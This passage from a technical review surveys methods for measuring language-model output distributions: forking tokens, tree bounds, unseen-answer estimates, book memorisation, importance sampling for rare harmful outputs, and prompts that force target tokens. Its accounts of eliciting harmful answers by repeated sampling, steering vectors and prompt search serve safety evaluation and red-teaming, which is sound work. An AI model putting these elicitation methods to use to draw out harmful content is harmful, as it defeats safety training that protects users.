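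The method requires about a million tokens per answer, and 30 endings give noisy estimates. For an outcome with a true probability of one half, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points. In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 endings per alternative on 100 exam questions, and 1,000 per alternative on two questions. They resampled at every token for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and at every sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model, both with 8 billion weights.

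With more samples, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The differences between repeated estimates fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if sampling noise were the only cause. Much of the fluctuation in earlier graphs was therefore noise, but the large forks were real. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues also found that pooling samples from neighbouring positions, except across a detected fork, made 30 samples about as accurate as 100. Pooling stopped helping at the largest forks, and testing only every 16th token missed much of the change at a fork. Both models were small and all the questions were multiple choice, so the pattern may not hold for open-ended writing.

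High entropy alone is a poor sign of a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of choosing between "company" and "company's", where the model is uncertain but the result is the same either way. Tokens that do change the result can be very short. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators such as the minus sign. In one year's problems, 83% of the forks came in the middle of a key step or right after one.

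Researchers disagree somewhat about when to branch. Yang and colleagues recommend branching early, because accuracy on MMLU fell sharply when they cut a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. They conclude that the earlier tokens had already committed the model to a path. This explanation is doubtful because, by the chain rule, a sampled beginning followed by a freshly sampled ending has the same distribution as an uninterrupted answer, so average accuracy should not change. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the decoding settings or the selection of answers to cut. *Fork-Think with Confidence* reports that very early forks often lowered accuracy.

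### Trees with a known remainder

Resampling estimates probabilities, but a program can also prove bounds on them by exploring the tree systematically. Starting from the prompt, it runs the model, keeps the branches whose probability is above some threshold, and repeats the process on each of them. The total probability of the branches it drops is known exactly, because the probabilities of all the branches sum to 1.

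Suppose the explored answers have a total probability of 0.93, and those among them with some property, such as containing an insult, have a total probability of 0.10. The unexplored answers have the remaining 0.07. The true probability of the property is therefore between 0.10, if none of the unexplored answers have it, and 0.17, if all of them do. If the program then explores answers with a total probability of 0.05, and those with the property account for 0.01, the unexplored probability shrinks to 0.02 and the interval narrows to between 0.11 and 0.13.

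Gross and colleagues applied probabilistic model checking, an engineering method for calculating the probability that a random process ever reaches a certain kind of state, to such trees. At each step, their tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. For the prompt "The player won because" and five further tokens, the tree for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build. The probability that the text used male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms.

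These figures are exact for the pruned tree but are only lower bounds for the model. The tool could discard up to 20% of the probability at each step, or more if it reached the limit of 15 tokens. After five steps, a tree that kept 80% each time would contain only 33% of the total. In that case, the true probability of male terms could be anywhere between about 4% and 71%, so the comparison between male and female terms may not hold for the full model.

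Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, add the missing upper bound. They prove that

P_tree ≤ P_model ≤ P_tree + remainder

for any property of a complete answer. The lower bound holds because every path in the tree has its true probability, and the upper bound assumes the worst about everything the program dropped. Their program drops tokens with a probability below 0.5%, paths with a total probability below 0.01%, and answers longer than 20 tokens.

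One experiment used a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. When trained on 15% of the possible parts, the model was already 100% accurate under greedy choice, but the explored valid plans had an average probability of only 0.907. Greedy choice doesn't reveal the other 0.093. When the model was trained on 70% of the parts, the interval for a valid plan was 0.974 to 1. With 1%, the explored valid plans had a probability of just 0.128 and the remainder was 0.863, so the interval was almost useless. Reopening the most probable dropped branches for five more rounds hardly improved it.

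The method also worked poorly on a model that writes chemical formulas, although that model had only 87 million weights. For the 90 prompts that produced at least one chemically valid molecule, the complete formulas found had an average total probability of 0.248, including 0.084 for valid molecules. Spieker and colleagues infer that about two thirds of the probability of complete formulas belonged to invalid molecules. That is correct for the formulas found, but about 0.75 of the probability was unexplored, so the probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 0.084 to 0.836 on average.

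The order of exploration makes a large difference. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the most probable unfinished branch. In the lake example, suppose the property is that the answer's last word is "cold". After the first run of the model, "cold" is the most probable branch, so the second run expands it. Finished answers with the property now have a total probability of 0.589, and the unfinished branch "very" has 0.245, so the property's probability is between 0.589 and 0.834. A third run expands "very" and gives the exact value, 0.796.

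Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order can resolve everything above a given probability ε in fewer runs. A tree explored this far contains every answer in the output set at threshold ε, apart from any with probability exactly ε, because the beginning of an answer is always at least as probable as the whole. The number of runs is also limited, because fewer than 1/ε beginnings of any one length can have a probability above ε, just as the output set can have at most 1/ε members. For answers of up to 100 tokens and ε = 0.0001, the program needs fewer than a million runs.

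They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was below a chosen level. Their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. This guarantee depends on the program that judges each answer, so if that program wrongly accepts insecure code, the interval will be wrong too.

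The tree method can't map long answers, because at a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for any practical tree to include it. The method can still determine properties that appear in the first few tokens, such as whether an answer opens with a refusal. For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the long reasoning and calculate bounds only for the answer that follows. Importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more common and then corrects for the change, can estimate some probabilities that a tree can't bound.

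If the program saves the logits at every point it expands, it can recalculate the finished tree for another temperature without running the model again. The remainder will change, and at high temperatures it may become too large for the bounds to be useful.

### Estimating what samples have missed

Ordinary sampling also gives information about outputs that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next sample will be new as the share of samples that appeared exactly once. If a program collects 1,000 answers to a prompt and 120 appeared only once, the estimated probability of a new answer is 12%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

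The method works because an answer that appeared once is an answer the sample nearly missed. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the exact relation for the continuations of a fixed text. Suppose an answer has a probability *p*. In *F* + 1 samples, it appears exactly once with a probability of

(F + 1) × p × (1 − p)^F

Dividing by *F* + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^F, which is the probability that none of *F* samples gives this answer and the next one does. Summing over all possible answers shows that the expected share of single appearances equals the probability of a new answer. The relation holds on average, so the estimate from a particular set of samples can be wrong.

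*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a limit on the error that holds for any distribution. With *N* independent samples, the estimate is, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, no further from the truth than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, this bound on the error is 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.6 points for 100,000. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the bound is weak at the sample sizes most people collect.

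A total of 12% for unseen answers could mean a dozen answers or a million. Estimating their number requires more information, such as how many answers appeared exactly twice. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a formula from ecology, where it estimates unseen species. If f₁ answers appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated number of unseen answers is

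f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If 120 answers appear once and 40 appear twice, this gives an estimate of about 174. The estimate tends to be too low because extremely rare answers hardly ever appear in the sample.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a similar approach to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knows. They asked models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, checked the names against reference works and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many requests. At this scale, the simplest Good–Turing formula multiplies the number of theorems seen twice by 10,000, so small random variations dominate the estimate. They therefore used a smoothed version that reduces such large multipliers.

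The table shows five of the nine models. The narrow count includes only results with "theorem" in their name, and the wide count also includes lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar results.

| Model | Narrow count, found | Narrow count, estimated total | Wide count, found | Wide count, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
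| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-4o listed fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but had a higher estimated total. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings based only on observed answers can be misleading. But some of their estimates are inconsistent. The wide count includes everything in the narrow one, yet from the narrow count to the wide one, the estimated total falls from 241 to 203 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 515 to 478 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The errors for these two models must be at least as large as those drops. The 20 theorems in one list also aren't independent samples, since a model rarely repeats a theorem within a list.

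The totals are also doubtful as measures of knowledge, because they estimate only what one prompt would eventually produce at one temperature. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named only 120 theorems, with an estimated total of 201, but it could probably discuss many others if asked about them by name. Spangher and colleagues express the same reservation about their own estimates, which cover only what their sampling method would find.

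All these figures depend on what counts as the same answer. Suppose ten requests for a French city produce "Paris" four times, "Paris." three times, and "It's Paris", "How about Paris?" and "Lyon" once each. If only identical texts count as the same, three answers appear once, and the estimated chance that the next answer is new is 30%. If answers that name the same city count as the same, only Lyon appears once, and the estimate drops to 10%. Exact comparison is useless for essays, because every sample is different and the estimate is always 100%. Sorting essays by plot or conclusion gives a more informative number, but the result depends partly on the choice of categories. The branching factor has the same weakness as exact comparison, because it counts two synonyms as two options.

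### Seeing many answers at once

People often want to read the answers themselves, but a long list is hard to take in. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. Many sampled five or ten answers to see what a prompt tended to produce. Before she could automate the process, one researcher had her husband and a student run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT. The interviewees agreed that single answers were misleading but had no common definition of variety. One wondered whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

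Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws many answers as paths through one graph. The paths merge where answers share words and split where they differ. Unlike the branches of a tree, paths that split can join again, so a template with a few changing words is easy to see. When they asked a model for short biographies of invented historical figures, the graph showed that most of the characters were called Elara and most of the biographies had the same structure.

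Three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, compared the graph with a plain list. With the graph, people judged more accurately and more quickly which of two sets of answers was more varied, and they strongly preferred it for that task. The list was better for finding specific differences between two sets and for understanding a single set in detail. Participants said they would like both.

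The graph works best for fairly short answers with a similar structure. Merging can mislead readers, because they may follow the beginning of one answer into the end of another and read a text that the model never generated. A graph of 50 samples will also probably miss an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, since the chance of drawing it even once is about 5%.

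## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The probability of one particular answer is easy to calculate, but the exact probability that an answer has some property is usually impossible to calculate. One pass through the model gives the next-token distribution at every position in a known text, and the chain rule then gives the probability of the whole text. Many answers can share a property, such as containing the word "very", so the property's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those answers. In the lake example, four of the seven leaves have the property, and their probabilities add up to 0.321. A real model has far too many possible answers to add up. A partial tree gives bounds that are guaranteed to hold, but if the property has a probability of one in a million, the total probability of the unexplored branches is usually much larger than that.

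### Exact probabilities for passages from books

Calculating the probability of a single string takes little compute, which makes it possible to measure how much of a book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, which requires no sampling. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 such passages. They used top-k decoding with *k* = 40 at temperature 1, so a passage has a probability of zero if any of its last 50 tokens is not among the model's 40 most probable tokens at that position.

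They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. That requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is rare for text a model hasn't seen. As a check, they tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, twelve orders of magnitude below the threshold.

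The study covered 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. Most models memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives the percentage of each book's text that lies in a continuation with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
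| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All three models were trained on both books, so training on a book doesn't necessarily make a model memorise it. Averaging across books hides these differences. In Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random passages from the same collection of nearly 200,000 books met the 0.1% threshold.

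Llama 3.1 70B also produced nearly all of the Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Cooper and colleagues used beam search, a deterministic rule that keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, and inserted a chapter heading whenever the model stopped. Under plain sampling, a text of 100,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁶ even if every token had a probability of 99%. The weights can therefore contain a text almost word for word even though sampling has a negligible chance of producing the complete text.

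The calculation covers only exact copies, so it excludes a passage with even one changed comma. Because many different strings would count as recognisable copies, the calculated figure is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a recognisable copy.

### Why ordinary sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate a property's probability is to sample many answers and count. If the probability is one in a billion, the chance that the property appears at least once in a billion answers is

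1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

If a model's answers have some property with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of seeing it in a thousand sampled answers is about one in a million. When none of a thousand answers has the property, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Estimating a probability μ with a standard error of 10% of μ takes about 100/μ answers, or 10¹¹ for a one-in-a-billion event.

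Rare outputs matter because models give so many answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Greedy decoding shows even less of what a model can output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

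Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these results. Any estimate of a very rare property needs a judge that raises false alarms less often than the property occurs. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would still receive at least one flag. Olmo's result implies that the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's answers less often than this, but its error rate may differ for other models' answers.

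### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the rare property more often, and then corrects for the change. Let *p(y)* be the probability of an answer *y* under the original model and *q(y)* its probability under the proposal. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the property is

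μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y)

where both sums run over all answers. The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by *q(y)*, but this turns it into an average over answers drawn from the proposal. A program can therefore sample *N* answers from the proposal and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × Φ(yᵢ)

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is a correction factor. Statisticians call it an importance weight, but it isn't one of the network's weights. Computing it for a known string y takes only one pass through each model.

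In the lake example, the answer "very" followed by the end marker has a probability of 0.0103. Suppose the proposal gives "very" a probability of 0.5 and then the end marker 0.5. This answer makes up a quarter of the samples, and each occurrence counts as 0.0103/0.25, or 0.041. The average over all samples is 0.0103, which matches the answer's original probability.

The estimate is correct on average whenever the proposal gives a positive probability to every answer that has the property and that the original model can produce. A softmax guarantees this, although truncating the proposal's distribution can undo it. The best possible proposal would be

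q*(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / μ

which produces only answers with the property and makes each of them more likely by the same factor, 1/μ. A single sample would then give the exact result. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ.

A proposal that raises the probability of some answers much more than others can give a badly wrong estimate that looks reliable. Suppose a rare event can happen in two ways, A with probability 10⁻⁸ and B with probability 10⁻⁶. The proposal produces A half the time but B no more often than before. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no B, so the estimate will be about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low. Every observed correction factor will be identical, so the estimate will look stable.

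Length makes the problem worse, because the correction factor for an answer is the product of the ratios at each token. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each at every step, while the proposal gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the factor by 0.83 or 1.25. The average ratio is 1, but the average of its square is

0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4 ≈ 1.042

Over 50 steps, the average squared factor grows to about 7.7, so a thousand samples give roughly the same precision as 130 ordinary ones. Over 500 steps, it reaches about 730 million, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few very large factors that the samples will probably not include.

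### Finding a proposal in parameter space

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposal model with the same architecture as the original and nearby weights θ + δ, where θ is the original weights and δ is a change found by training. The same weights produce every next-token distribution, so a single δ can adjust all of these distributions in ways that depend on the text so far. The method keeps the original weights fixed and uses the changed model only to estimate what the original would do.

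Training begins with δ at zero. In each round, the program samples 128 texts from the current proposal and adjusts δ to raise a score minus a penalty. The score is a smoother substitute for the event and varies even when the event is absent. The event itself would be a poor score because at first none of the 128 texts is likely to contain it. If the event is that a particular token appears, the score is the average log-probability of that token over all positions.

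The penalty measures how far the proposal has moved from the original. At each position in a sampled text, it adds

Σ q(u) ln( q(u) / p(u) )

where the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary and the probabilities are those for the next token. Without the penalty, the proposal could learn to write the target token constantly, in contexts where the original would hardly ever use it. The program increases the penalty when the correction factors in a batch become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even enough. After 300 rounds, it freezes the proposal and draws new samples for the estimate.

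Testing this method requires knowing the true probability, which Yang and colleagues estimated for single tokens with a shortcut. The probability that a token ever appears is the chance that it comes first, plus the chance that it first appears second, and so on. Their program samples ordinary runs of text and, at each position up to the target's first appearance, records the probability that the target comes next. It adds these probabilities within each run and averages the sums across runs. In the lake example with "very" as the target, a run that begins with "cold" contributes 0.245 + 0.114 = 0.359, and any other run contributes 0.245. The average is 0.321, the same as the sum of the four leaves. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the target never appears, and the same runs can be used for every token in the vocabulary.

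The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). The events included single tokens, combinations of tokens, and texts that a simple classifier scored as profane. The main accuracy target was that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

For ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token GPT-2 Small continuations, the trained proposals needed about 1,100 samples on average, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the computation used to train each proposal, plain sampling required about 950 times as much computation. For events in this range, the ratio stayed above 800 at every accuracy level shown and for all three lengths tested (10, 30 and 50 tokens).

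The gains were much smaller for combinations. The table shows events in which GPT-2 Small writes three words in the given order, not necessarily next to each other, within ten tokens. The last column divides the computation for plain sampling by the computation for the new method, including training.

| Words in order | Probability | Plain samples needed | Proposal samples needed | Gain in computation |
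|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For the most common event, training a proposal takes about 59 times as much compute as simply sampling. The method starts to take less compute than sampling when the event's probability falls to a few in 100,000.

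The computation needed to check the estimates, more than to make them, limited the size of the models Yang and colleagues tested. They had to repeat each estimate many times to measure its spread, and the single-token tests alone took about 25 million passes through the models, each with a batch of 128 texts. They tested Gemma 2 only on ten-token continuations, where the estimates generally had larger errors than for GPT-2 Small. It isn't clear how well the method would work on a current model writing thousands of tokens.

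The largest gains are also for single-token events, which don't need the method because the shortcut used for checking gives their probabilities more accurately. These events fairly test whether the method can find a good proposal, but a failure such as deleting a database has no such shortcut and may be harder to cover. If the substitute score favours only some of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate will be too low, as in the example of A and B.

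### Other ways to reach rare outputs

Angell and colleagues build a proposal without changing the weights. They add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations as it runs. The vector is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. To limit the correction factors, they mix the altered model's probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original after some number of tokens. After the switch, the proposal gives the same probabilities as the original model, so the correction factor stops changing.

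With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to check estimates of much rarer outputs. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The paper also reports an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which no reference value can confirm.

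Yang and colleagues trained a steering vector with their own score and penalty. For single tokens, changing the weights gave larger gains than the vector did, especially when they required more accuracy. This suggests that a fixed vector is too simple to adjust all the next-token distributions well. Angell and colleagues build their vector from examples of the behaviour, so this result isn't a direct comparison with their method.

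Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids training a proposal by changing one answer repeatedly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, to find out how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The program cuts the current story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It always accepts the new version if the reading difficulty rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability of

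exp(−b × fall in difficulty)

where *b* sets the strength of the preference for difficult text. For stories of a fixed length, the model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule. A final calculation combines runs at several values of *b* and removes the effect of the preference.

With about 400 million generated tokens, this method reached much rarer levels of difficulty than plain sampling did with the same number. Running the chains for twice as long still changed some of the rarest estimates considerably, so Dorman and colleagues trust those mainly for their order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times in a row, which the readability formula counts as one very long word. The model still gave this text a high probability, much as ada did with its rows of zeros.

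This approach only requires continuing a partial text, so it can work without access to the weights. But it explores in small steps and needs a score that rises on the way to the event. When Yang and colleagues ran it with slightly more computation than their own method, it never found any of the single-token events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Liu and colleagues also sample only from the original model, but they generate more continuations from promising beginnings. Suppose ten partial answers each represent a probability of 0.1, and only one looks likely to lead to the event. The method can make five copies of that one, each representing 0.02, and keep five of the other nine at random, each representing 0.18. The total is still 1, and the final estimate is correct on average even if the method's predictions about the beginnings are poor. The method groups the beginnings first by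 the model's internal activations and later by a score for the text so far.

The gain is modest. For a toxic continuation of one children's story, with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping at random was less than a fifth as efficient. The best version's estimates still had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself. In the same test, estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues varied more than plain sampling would have with the same number of samples, which shows that a poor proposal can increase the variance. The reference value came from only about 13 toxic answers among a million, so small differences in average error between the methods mean little.

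Samples from the original model also remain useful when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a text counted as toxic and reused the old samples. The true probability rose to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and their best versions estimated it to within about 2%. The two methods with specially built proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples had concentrated on the original, narrower event.

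Extrapolation answers a different question, which is how bad the worst prompt is likely to be among many that nobody has tested. In a 2025 paper, Erik Jones and colleagues used statistics for extreme values to predict this from a smaller set of test prompts. If a share *F* of prompts have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

If one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will too. Predicting risks higher than any in the test set also requires assuming that the extreme values follow a regular pattern.

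The prediction still needs a failure probability for each test prompt. Angell and colleagues explain that Jones and colleagues found sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. A single pass through the model computes this probability exactly, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used importance-sampling estimates instead and predicted the worst risks in a held-out set well. Both sets came from a random split of the same 7,725 requests, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions would hold if users began to ask different things.

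### Rare outputs and rare prompts

A failure rate of one in a million can mean two very different things. A model might fail once in a million samples on every prompt, or it might fail every time on one prompt in a million. The average is

Σ D(x) × P(failure | x)

where *D(x)* is the probability of receiving prompt *x*, and it is the same in both cases. In the second case, anyone who finds the prompt can cause the failure whenever they like, and sampling other prompts many times won't reveal it.

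*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random prompt makes a model output a given rare token. Wu and Hilton draw each input token independently from a fixed distribution, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The models, which have one, two or four layers, always choose the most probable token, so only the input is random. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, are between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but each method can use only 65,536 runs of the model.

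Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate these probabilities, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that raise the target token's logit, then corrects for sampling them more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding such inputs. One version records the final hidden state for many ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This creates *n*² artificial hidden states from *n* inputs, and some of them may give the target token the highest logit even if no real input in the sample did.

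Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might still work when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. But its accuracy depends on the two parts of the hidden state being independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this assumption with a gradual search. The program starts from typical hidden states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats. The final, tiny probability is the product of the larger shares of states that pass each stage. The accuracy of the result depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the hidden states that real inputs produce.

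They also show that the ranking of methods depends on how one scores the errors. With *p* as the true probability and *q* as the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. When it treated the two kinds of error about equally, their method did better than recombining hidden states for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well for the two-layer model. When it punished underestimates heavily, recombination could do better, because its errors tended to be overestimates.

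## Which outputs a different prompt can bring out

An answer that is impossible for one prompt can be possible for another with the same weights. With greedy choice, the toy model always completes "The lake is" with "cold", so it never gives an empty answer. When the prompt is "The lake is cold", the end marker has the highest logit, so the model always gives an empty answer.

The reachable set contains every output that at least one allowed prompt can make the model produce. Under unrestricted sampling this is every string, as it is for a single prompt, so a useful definition needs either greedy choice or a threshold. For a collection *X* of allowed prompts and a threshold ε, the reachable set is

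R_ε(X) = { y : P(y | x) ≥ ε for at least one x in X }

The outputs a model can produce depend as much on the choice of allowed prompts, *X*, as on the weights. If *X* includes requests to repeat a given text, a model that copies well can produce almost any short text, and we learn little from the set of possible outputs beyond the model's ability to copy.

### States, control inputs and reachable sets

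Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how far an operator can steer a system with the available inputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?* by describing generation in four parts.

- The state is the text so far.
- The control input at each step is either a token or nothing.
- The transition appends the control token if there is one, and otherwise appends a token that the model generates.
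- The readout is the last *r* tokens of the text.

In their setting, the experimenter puts a prompt of up to *k* tokens before a fixed text x₀. An output is reachable from x₀ if some such prompt makes the model produce it immediately after x₀ under greedy decoding. For example, if x₀ is "The lake is", the prompt "In January," might produce the output "frozen". Tokens the experimenter typed don't count as output. A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every x₀.

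Nobody can test every output, so Bhargava and colleagues also defined a version of controllability for a dataset of texts and target outputs. A model is *k*-ε controllable on the dataset if the share of cases where no prompt of up to *k* tokens brings out the target is at most ε. (This ε is not a probability threshold.) If prompts of up to ten tokens bring out the target in 97 of 100 cases, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on those 100 cases.

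### A bound for one attention layer

An attention layer computes a score between each position and every position it can draw on, exponentiates the scores, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors. Its query and key matrices determine the scores, and its value matrix produces the vectors. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If these values are σ_q, σ_k and σ_v for the three matrices, the exponentiated score between a fixed token and a prompt token is at most e^α, where

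α = σ_q σ_k M_u M_x / √d_key

M_u and M_x are the greatest lengths of the input vectors for the prompt and the fixed text, respectively, and d_key is the number of entries in a key vector.

Suppose the aim is to make the layer output a particular target vector at one position of the fixed text. With no prompt, the layer's output there has a component of length *w* at right angles to the target, which the prompt has to cancel. Bhargava and colleagues proved that no prompt of *k* tokens can do this if

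w > k × e^α σ_v M_u / g

where *g* is the sum of the exponentiated scores between that position and the fixed text.

The proof compares the fixed text's share of the weighted average with the prompt's. If the prompt's exponentiated scores add up to *D*, the fixed text's share is g/(g + D), so the unwanted component shrinks to wg/(g + D). The prompt's own contribution has length at most σ_v M_u D/(g + D), so it can cancel the unwanted component only if wg ≤ σ_v M_u D. For a prompt of *k* tokens, *D* is at most k e^α. For example, if *g* = 100, e^α = 5, σ_v M_u = 1 and *w* = 0.5, the prompt needs at least ten tokens.

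This bound links the weights directly to what a layer can output, but it is often weak. If prompt vectors can have norms as large as those of the fixed text, *w* is at most σ_v M_u, and *g* is at most e^α times the number of fixed tokens. The bound then excludes nothing once the prompt has as many tokens as the fixed text. It also assumes that every prompt token could get the highest conceivable score, which real tokens may never come close to.

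The bound also applies to the output vector of a single layer on its own, not to the text that a whole network writes. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked whether every output vector has an input that produces it. With attention alone, some vectors can be unreachable for a substantial range of weights. For almost all weights, every vector becomes reachable once the network normalises the layer's input and adds the original input back to the layer's output, as GPT-style models do. This is because normalisation limits the size of the layer's contribution, while the added input can be any vector. However, a prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to real tokens, so this theorem doesn't determine which texts are reachable either.

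### What ten tokens could do in 2023

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next output of Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They succeeded for the true next token in more than 97% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, each 8 to 32 tokens long. A good model usually gives that token a fairly high probability anyway, so they also tried harder targets. For 25 passages, they targeted the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and succeeded with at least 85% of them.

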